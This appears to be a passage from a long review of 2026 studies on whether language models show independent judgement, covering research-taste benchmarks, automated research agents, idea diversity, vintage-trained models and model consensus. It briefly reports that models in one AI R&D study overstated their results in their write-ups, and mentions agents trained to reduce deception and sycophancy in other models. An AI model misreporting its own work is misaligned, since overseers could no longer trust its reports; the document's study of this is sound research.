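A model that produces many ideas also needs to be able to pick out the ones worth pursuing. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that their best automatic judge matched the reviewers' rankings only 53 per cent of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more careful test, built from proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers were strongly confident.

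Each model had to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimated that choosing by other researchers' scores would give the same answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in this larger group, although they were among the leaders on general tests of how well models work as agents.

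Someone who tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the order of the models means little. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models wrote very little and couldn't search the web.

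*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. This possibility is worth considering because experts' scores for untested prompting ideas had predicted the results so poorly. But a model that chose at random would also score about 50 per cent. To distinguish the two, someone would have to test whether the model has a perspective at all, by checking that it makes the same choices when the proposals are reworded or reordered. They would then have to test whether that perspective is a good one, by carrying out the proposals in the pairs where the model and the researchers disagree.

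### Whole research projects

Other tests have given models a problem and let them work on it for longer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently found that trains a model to teach itself from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. In these early results, recent frontier models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The models overstated their results in their write-ups.

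This is a demanding standard because the comparison was with a method that had succeeded. Most people who try to invent a training method presumably fail too, and nobody gave human researchers the same problem under the same conditions. The comparison also involved only one method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions from two papers that were not yet public, one about controlling a model's personas and the other about detecting when a model receives unexpected data. The agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that could run programs and search the web, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

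The agents failed despite having reasonable ideas and technical skill. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical faults they met. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

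Criticism did not help much. An automatic reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human graders later listed. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started over with a new approach, though each finished with more than half of its budget for model use left.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design. They reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

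The same Claude model did very well when it had a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

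In that study, the agents could use public benchmarks to see whether each attempt was an improvement. Benchmarks are a weaker check than a proof checker, since a model can do well on a benchmark without behaving well elsewhere, but they gave the agents a reason to abandon whatever wasn't working. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received only written criticism, so they had to decide for themselves which objections were fatal. They gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones.

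### How varied the ideas are

In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had their program write 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 were distinct, although the prompt listed the earlier titles and told the model not to repeat them, and new ideas became rarer the longer the program ran. The study identified duplicates by comparing embeddings, which can miss real differences between ideas that use similar words, but 95 per cent is too many duplicates for that flaw to explain.

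The largest study of variety, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), compares models' research ideas with those in 11,683 published papers. The papers came from three machine-learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and used the paper's discussion of related research to identify four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed a new idea.

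Chen and colleagues sorted every idea by why the project was worth doing and by its method, with seven labels for each. The reasons included a result that lacked an explanation and two lines of research that had never been connected. The methods included deriving a formal result, building a tool and combining existing approaches. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels. On a test set of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

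They measured how evenly each source spread its ideas over the labels with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ_i p_i log p_i) / log 7

Here p_i is the share of ideas with label i. H is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label.

| | Published papers | Range across nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason: to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
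| Evenness across reasons (H) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across methods (H) | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The models strongly tended to propose combining things. In a closer look at two of them, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main action in 34 per cent of ideas was to "integrate", compared with 2 per cent of the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something. Letting the two models reason at length before answering strengthened the tendency to combine. For Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas that aimed to connect separate lines of work rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

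Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas fell into fewer kinds than those in the published papers, but they scored slightly better for identifying a precise problem and avoiding stock phrases. When two models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved further from the human pattern. If a field's own literature encourages this narrowness, giving a model less of that literature might be one remedy.

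These findings lend support to the sceptical view that models only recombine, since the models combined ideas more often than they did anything else. But the comparison favours people in several ways. A model that is given a handful of papers and told to look for gaps across them will naturally connect them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but the models still started from a set of papers. The human authors never had to start from that list. Their ideas had also been through months of experiments and a review process that rejects many papers, while each model wrote its idea in one go.

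The comparison is also between single models and the thousands of researchers who wrote the published papers. One researcher's life's work might look just as narrow as one model's output. This is less of a problem because different models were narrow in the same way, whereas two researchers with narrow interests would often have different ones. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from the same list, their ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the idea in the real paper.

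Similar ideas are a problem even if each of them is good. Suppose that 100 people each pursue a different idea with a 2 per cent chance of an important result, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. If all of them instead follow the same suggestion from a model, and it is twice as promising, the chance is 4 per cent. (The figures are invented, and real users of a model would not all receive exactly the same suggestion.)

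Two experiments that *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) cites found a milder version of this trade-off. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's help as more creative on average, but those stories were more like one another. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people brainstorm with ChatGPT and with a deck of creative prompts. People produced more ideas and more detailed ones with ChatGPT, but their ideas were more similar to other people's.

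### From research ideas to human questions

Ratings of novelty are weak evidence of whether a model has a perspective, since a perspective need not be original. How a model responds when its reasons fail is more relevant, and Kirgis and colleagues observed this. Their agents gave up particular claims that their experiments did not support, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had faked results to save them. That is part of independent judgement, but the agents rarely questioned the approach that had produced the claims. Ruth left the sect after catching its leader in a lie, whereas an agent like these might have noted a reservation about him and stayed.

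Lack of variety is ambiguous evidence. A thinker with a definite outlook tends to return to the same kinds of argument, so we should expect some narrowness from a model with a perspective. But a habit of combining things is a style of working, which a model can have without holding any view for a reason. When models from different companies share the habit, it is also unlikely to be a view that any of them reached independently. Variety matters more for users, who may stop coming up with alternatives if many of them take advice from a few similar systems. We would need separate evidence to know whether models' opinions are as alike as their research ideas.

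The results about novelty probably apply to human questions too, and a copied moral idea would be harder to find than a copied method. Gupta and Pruthi's experts could search a fairly small technical literature, but an argument about promises to the dead might have appeared in a sermon, a novel or a letter to a newspaper, in any language. A reader who had never seen it could easily think the model invented it.

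Human questions have no real equivalent of the execution study. A trial of some social proposals, such as a four-day working week, can show what happens to output or sleep, but people would still have to agree on how much each matters. There is even less to observe when the question is about a promise to a dead friend. This makes the fall in the model's scores more worrying. Experts who read its proposals were too impressed, and they found out only because other people spent 100 hours on each idea. Nobody can correct a first impression of a moral argument that way. Readers can look for hidden assumptions and test the argument on other cases, but these checks rely on the same sort of judgement that produced the first impression.

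It is less clear whether the habit of joining things together carries over to human questions, since Chen and colleagues studied only science and engineering. On the promise question, a model with this habit would probably try to reconcile respect for the friend's wishes with the interests of the living, which might be good advice. But to reach the idea that promises to the dead weaken with time, it would have to replace an assumption about how promises end, and the models in the study proposed replacing things much less often than people did.

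## Models kept from later or expert knowledge

In the studies of research ideas, nobody knew exactly what text the models had been trained on, and no panel of experts could fix that weakness. Researchers can address it by choosing the training text themselves. If they leave out a view and the model reaches it anyway, the model did not copy it.

A failure on this test is hard to interpret, because the model may only be too small or badly trained. A success is also hard to interpret, because the view may combine things that were in the text, as Swanson's hypothesis did, or it may be luck. If a researcher draws a thousand answers and picks the one that later events confirmed, the judgment is the researcher's and not the model's.

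Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in early 2026. As Zhang (2026) describes it in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a developer would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it produced general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That knowledge would include the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Einstein published in 1907 and which Zahavy thinks a language model could not have come up with. Finding the rest of the theory would still be a remarkable achievement, but Zahavy already considers it plausible.

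Asking a current model to judge an old dispute would be much cheaper, but the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did and Lorentz's did not. Across five episodes, it was right 87 per cent of the time when the names were left in and 48 per cent when they were disguised, which is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling answers. But recall may not explain the whole drop, because the model's score also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, on two episodes that were constructed as controls and that it presumably couldn't have remembered.

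Zhang avoided the problem by inventing worlds whose laws differ from real physics. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of events, inferred rules and used them to make predictions. They passed every required stage in 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In the last world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to real physics. Having seen the standard answer can evidently hinder a model, which is a reason to try models that haven't.

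### Three models from the past

A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), an early attempt at something like Hassabis's test, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could reach the physics of the following decades. The model's answers showed glimpses of the idea that light comes in discrete amounts. But before further tuning it tended to give classical explanations, and Hla doubts that it understood what it wrote.

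In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on books, parliamentary debates, court records and other documents from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released talkie, the largest of the three models, with *Introducing talkie*. It was trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared all three models. The science scores below are for the base models, and the recall scores are for versions tuned to answer questions.

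| | Machina Mirabilis | TypewriterLM | talkie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of historical text | About 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Easier school science questions answered correctly | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled with the right year | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled, with or without the year | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

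The science questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options. Qwen3-4B, a modern base model with 4 billion parameters, got 77.4 per cent of them right.

In the first of two kinds of test on talkie, Levine and colleagues measured how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They expressed this "surprise" in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability under the model, divided by the text's length in bytes. A 100-byte description with a probability of 1 in 2^120 therefore scores 1.2. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that anticipated events would assign their descriptions a higher probability, so the method could in principle detect foresight. But some of the rise probably reflects newer words, such as "transistor", in the descriptions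 of later events.

The other test was to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The researchers showed vintage models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Larger models did better, but every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting solution, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests it understood inverse functions. Perhaps it did, but with 100 attempts, a model that copied the example with small changes might also have found the answer.

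Talkie's forecasts were unimpressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that the model predicted that a second world war was unlikely and that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September they were still presenting the April model. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, has a newer result for that model. Talkie's base version did best in every category when the researchers scored models by the probabilities they gave to authentic answers. That makes talkie a good record of how people wrote before 1931, but it doesn't show that talkie can think beyond them.

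### How later knowledge gets in

Keeping a century of text out of a model is difficult. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through new introductions and footnotes in old books, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a serial that began before 1913 and kept appearing, but was catalogued under the date of its first volume.

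The low leakage figures may understate how much leaked. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for only about a third of the events before its cutoff, so it may also have read about many later events that it can't recall on request. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values could leak without any checkable fact that would reveal the leak. A history book from the 1960s could teach a model to disapprove of segregation even if the model never learned who was president.

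Later knowledge and views can also enter through modern models used in training. To make talkie follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, then trained it on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the smaller version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. For anyone interested in talkie's moral views, a judge with Claude's views is a much bigger problem than the lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example answers could use only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Even so, Claude wrote questions to go with a first set of a thousand answers, and a model chose which to keep.

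A stricter filter leaves less text, and these models are already weak. Talkie does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model an eighth of its size, at choosing sensible endings for descriptions of everyday activities. This is partly because the scanned text contains errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT, but a larger collection would probably be harder to filter.

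A prompt can reveal the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They trained three small modern models to stop disclosing what they knew about each of 20 famous algorithms, then gave them programming problems that required that algorithm. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm. Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20. With step-by-step hints, two of the models each recovered all 20 at least once.

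One of the nine algorithms finds the winner of an election in which somebody has more than half the votes. It reads the votes one at a time, keeping one name and a counter. The counter goes up when a vote matches the name and down when it doesn't, and when it reaches zero, the next vote supplies a new name. The name it holds at the end is the winner. The method is easy to follow once explained, but none of the models found it unaided. With step-by-step hints, one of them succeeded every time.

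Even the prompts without hints contained a lot of useful information. One specified how fast a shortest-path algorithm should be, which implied that such an algorithm existed. That is a large hint by Gowers's measure, which counts the bits of hint an expert would need. Dijkstra had no such assurance when he devised his algorithm in the 1950s. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have kept some of the suppressed knowledge, so the models' true ability to reinvent could be even lower. But these models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

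*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers an unsolved problem a stronger test than any of these, because nobody has an answer that could leak to the model. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture meets that standard. Human questions have no equivalent test, because we would not know if a model had solved one. We can at least use past cases in which most people later changed their minds.

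### Models that have forgotten one subject

Vintage models lack nearly everything modern science has discovered. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) instead kept modern knowledge and removed one topic, producing what they call a naive model. They wanted to know whether ignorance of a field could help a model have new ideas about it, as newcomers to a science sometimes do.

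They chose four topics: dental hygiene, vaccination, neuroevolution (improving neural networks by mutation and selection) and backpropagation (the standard way to work out how a network's parameters should change). For dental hygiene and neuroevolution, they trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch, after discarding every training example that contained a word from a list, such as "toothbrush". Training from scratch is too expensive for larger models, so for each of the four topics they also took a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on unfiltered text, and kept training it on filtered conversations until it did badly on the topic. Neural networks tend to lose knowledge that further training doesn't reinforce.

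The study compared each naive model with an ordinary version of the same model, and with that ordinary version told to pretend it had never heard of the topic. Each produced 32 ideas for each of three requests, such as one for help inventing something to clean between the teeth. Gemini 3.1 Pro then acted as a mentor and developed every idea into a proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the ideas and the proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

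The small naive model, trained on no text about dentistry, suggested a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone" that the user pushes around with the tongue. The ordinary model suggested adding Bluetooth to a toothbrush. The judge rated the naive model's ideas as more novel than those of the other two models, but less feasible. Mentoring removed the difference in feasibility, and the naive model's ideas were still rated more novel. In neuroevolution, however, all the small models gave generic advice, and their scores did not differ significantly.

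At 7 billion parameters, the naive models scored higher for novelty on dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, both before and after mentoring. Before mentoring, their ideas were mostly about as useful as the other models', and scored higher in dental hygiene. After mentoring, they scored higher for usefulness too, except against the ordinary model in dental hygiene, and their feasibility scores were competitive. Models naive about backpropagation did not score significantly higher on any measure. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect the subject was too hard for a model of that size.

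Telling the small model to pretend to be ignorant did not have the same effect. It explained what a toothbrush is, or sometimes ignored the instruction altogether. If larger models behave the same way, a user who tells a chatbot to forget everything philosophers have written about promises will still get an answer shaped by their writing.

The evidence that ignorance produces *better* ideas is much weaker. The scoring rules gave an exact match with a well-known technique at most 3 for novelty, while the examples of an 8 included autonomous navigation systems and devices powered by motion. A mouth-cleaning drone therefore scores higher than dental floss, even though floss is a good answer to the question. Nobody built any of the inventions. The model-written research ideas that Si and colleagues studied also looked more novel than experts' ideas until people tried them.

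It is also unclear whose ideas the final proposals were. When one naive model was asked about neural network architecture, it apparently took "architecture" to mean buildings, and proposed a composition that "resonates with the natural frequencies of the universe". Gemini, acting as mentor, turned this into a network of coupled oscillators. If that is a good idea, most of the credit belongs to Gemini, which knew the field. Gemini was also instructed not to invent an unrelated product when an idea was only generic advice. The ordinary models gave more such advice, so they had less to gain from its help.

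The 7-billion-parameter models had not completely forgotten their topics either, so they can't show that a model reached something absent from its training text. The smaller models could show this, but only for topics that a list of words can remove from the text. Consciousness and promising would be very hard to remove because people refer to both in almost everything they write.

### Rejecting the morality of the training text

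For human questions, the most relevant test would be whether a model trained on text from before 1800 or 1900 comes to reject a moral view that prevailed at the time. No published experiment appears to test this directly.

The nearest study is *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues propose using vintage models to let people question the past. They had 240 people talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before the conversation, both groups thought on average that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do now. That belief disappeared in the group that talked with talkie and barely changed in the other.

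To prepare the task, Yakura and colleagues asked both models to judge 12 practices, sampling each answer 25 times. The models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the ground that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This fits an analysis by Polay, Farr and Jack that found serious historical distortions in talkie. Múlt-kor reports the analysis in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), whose title describes the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist.

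For eight of the practices, Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's view with an old Gallup poll, and it matched the majority on five. The three mismatches are weak evidence of independent judgement, because coin flips would match at least five of eight about 36 per cent of the time. The polls were also taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after, and talkie learned from people who published, whose views may have differed from the public's.

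More promisingly, participants often pointed out in the conversations that talkie endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. Ruth left her sect after noticing a similar conflict between principle and practice. But the study measured how the conversations affected people, so we can't tell from it whether talkie ever gave up a judgement because of the conflict.

A proper test has to account for people who already dissented at the time. By 1800, for example, English readers could find Quaker pamphlets against slavery and the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved. A model trained only on text from before then might condemn slavery by repeating them. If it condemned slavery because it found their arguments better, that would show independent judgement, but not that it had reached a new view.

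Jeremy Bentham offers a better case. In about 1785, when England punished sex between men with death, he wrote an essay arguing that it harmed nobody and that the law should not punish it. He never published the essay, but in 1789 he published the principle behind it, that actions are right if they promote happiness. A model trained on English books from before 1800 could read the principle with little chance of reading that conclusion. We also know that a person could reach the conclusion from much the same books, because Bentham did. However, little text survives from that period, and most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century. A cutoff of 1850 might be more practical, and Bentham's essay was still unpublished then.

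Researchers could train one copy of the model on all the text and another on the same text after removing every criticism of the practice they could find. The second copy would show whether the model can reach the view without dissenters to copy. They would have to teach both copies to answer questions without feedback from a modern judge, perhaps by rewarding correct answers in arithmetic and logic. The prompts should not name the practice. A researcher might instead ask which laws of the day were hardest to defend by the principles their supporters accepted.

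One dissenting answer would be weak evidence of an independent view. If 3 per cent of the relevant text condemned a practice, a model that only reproduced the spread of opinion would condemn it in about three of every 100 answers, and would have a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Researchers should instead measure whether the rate rises after the model has reasoned about the arguments. If it rises from 3 to 40 per cent, for example, they should check that it does not rise as much for an equally rare view with worse arguments behind it, such as the view that charging any interest on a loan is a sin, because otherwise the model may only have become more contrary. They should also check that the model can spot the same kind of inconsistency in a dull case, such as the rules of a lending library. If it cannot, a failure on the moral question would reflect a weakness in its reasoning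 in general.

No design can fully solve the problem of scoring. The researchers would count it as a success if the model condemned what people condemn today, so they would be using present-day opinion to verify its answers. They could reduce the problem by having people with different moral views rate the model's arguments instead of its conclusions. But if a model trained on text from before 1800 objected to a practice that almost everyone accepted then and still accepts now, the raters would have no later change of opinion to compare the objection with.

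## Whether models voice human consensus

Talkie repeated many of the prejudices of its day, and critics often suspect that current models repeat today's consensus. But "consensus" can mean several things, and a model can match one of them without matching the others.

The majority view on a question is the answer that more than half of people give. The average view is the mean of people's answers on a scale, and it can be a view that hardly anyone holds. If half a country rates a policy 1 out of 9 and the other half rates it 9, the average is 5. Expert agreement is the extent to which specialists give the same answer, whatever the public thinks. Agreement among models is the extent to which different models give the same answer, which need not be popular with any group of people.

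Even a model that always gave the majority view might not resemble anyone. Suppose a survey asks people about three statements (the shares are invented).

| | Share of people | A promise to the dead binds as firmly as one to the living | A promise to a living friend binds even if keeping it helps nobody | A promise to a dead friend binds even if keeping it helps nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
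| Strict promise-keepers | 30% | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| People who care mainly about results | 35% | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| People who think death loosens a promise | 35% | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Majority view | | Agree (65%) | Agree (65%) | Disagree (70%) |

A model that always sided with the majority would give the answers in the last row. Nobody in the survey holds all of these views, and nobody could hold them consistently, because the first two statements together imply the third. Political philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Such a model would be too inconsistent to have a perspective.

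### Philosophers and economists

Professional philosophers disagree about a great deal, so a model that portrays them accurately has to give different answers for different philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether seven models do this, using 277 philosophers who had answered parts of a survey. They gave each model a philosopher's profile, which included details such as speciality and doctoral university, and had it answer 100 questions as that person. Answers ran from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it. The average variance of the answers to a question was 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the models' imitations. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same opinion.

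The models also exaggerated the differences between specialities. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points. Shi and Haupt conclude that models produce an "artificial consensus" where experts disagree.

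Shi and Haupt's evidence is weaker than it looks, because they ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose 60 per cent of philosophers accept a view, 40 per cent reject it, and nothing in their profiles predicts which. A model that had learned these shares exactly would still answer "accept" for all 277 philosophers, so its answers would have zero variance, compared with 0.24 among the philosophers themselves. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate small differences between groups. If 55 per cent of specialists and 45 per cent of other philosophers accept a view, the most likely answer is "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work. Until someone measures it, we can't tell how much of the missing disagreement the models failed to learn and how much is missing because of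 the temperature setting.

The models in that study were also imitating other people. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) came closer to asking models for their own opinions. They told 15 models from five companies to answer as expert economists, and gave them 885 propositions that panels of leading economists had voted on since 2011. They counted how often two models, or two economists, chose the same point on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

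| | Two models agree | Two economists agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All propositions | 69.4% | 39.1% |
| The third that divided economists least | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| The third that divided economists most | 61.0% | 31.2% |

Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as often as models from the same company. Models also agreed with each other more often than economists did, partly because the models answered more cautiously. They almost never chose "strongly agree", which economists chose 13 per cent of the time, and they chose "agree" for 60 per cent of propositions. Two models that answered at random in those proportions would give the same answer about 44 per cent of the time. For two economists answering at random in their own proportions, the figure would be about 28 per cent, leaving out abstentions. By this rough calculation, the way models used the scale explains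 about half of the gap in agreement rates.

On average, the models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the panel of economists. Each model gave the panel's most common answer on between 45 and 65 per cent of the propositions. When the economists were divided, the models moved further from that answer but still mostly agreed among themselves.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

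*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of agreement among models. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the answers seemed to compare it to either a river or a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warned that people who keep reading similar text may come to think more alike.

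Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. They had Claude Fable 5 record what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, but there were 37 comparisons in all, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. In the 2,150 original answers they could obtain, the river's share was 90.2 per cent and the weaver's only 3.3 per cent. The original description was therefore wrong, but the models had one favourite comparison instead of two, which hardly makes them look more imaginative. Most of the rarer comparisons appeared only in answers that offered a choice of several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, the river's share was 85 per cent.

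The reanalysis casts more doubt on the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which average about 0.11. But two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and an essay about oxygen, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times as many, so some convergence remains after allowing for the shared subject.

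Neither paper compared the models with people, who might choose the river just as often because it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot that collected answers from people online, but did not use it as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Both sets of results support the claim that models from different companies use the same metaphor most often but can also produce many others. They don't show whether models' answers are less varied than people's.

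### Comparisons with people and the web

Models can be compared with people, at least roughly, on single words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "name a tree" and "name a tool", eight times each, and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first example that American students thought of. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. For example, 31 per cent of students named oak first when listing trees. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. But the students were a fairly uniform group, so a broader sample of people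 would probably have given more varied answers.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human opinion essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models. The main argument was unique within its debate in 65.3 per cent of the human essays and 3.4 per cent of the models' essays. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed, while another wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred.

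The newspaper presumably invited its writers partly because they disagreed, so the comparison makes people look more varied than they are. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's essays on a debate to one representative argument, which hides any variety within a model. Their comparison of supporting points is probably fairer. Among essays that made the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. The models' points were often general and hedged, while the writers' were more often concrete.

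Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked whether models are becoming more varied. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They split the replies into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure of variety is

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. D is the effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims give D = 4, but if one of them makes up 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, D is only about 1.2.

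Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an average score of 2,621, but the first 40 or so results of a Google search scored 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the variety in the search results. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and giving models web pages to draw on made them more varied. The measure counts claims whether or not they are true, so some of the variety could be error.

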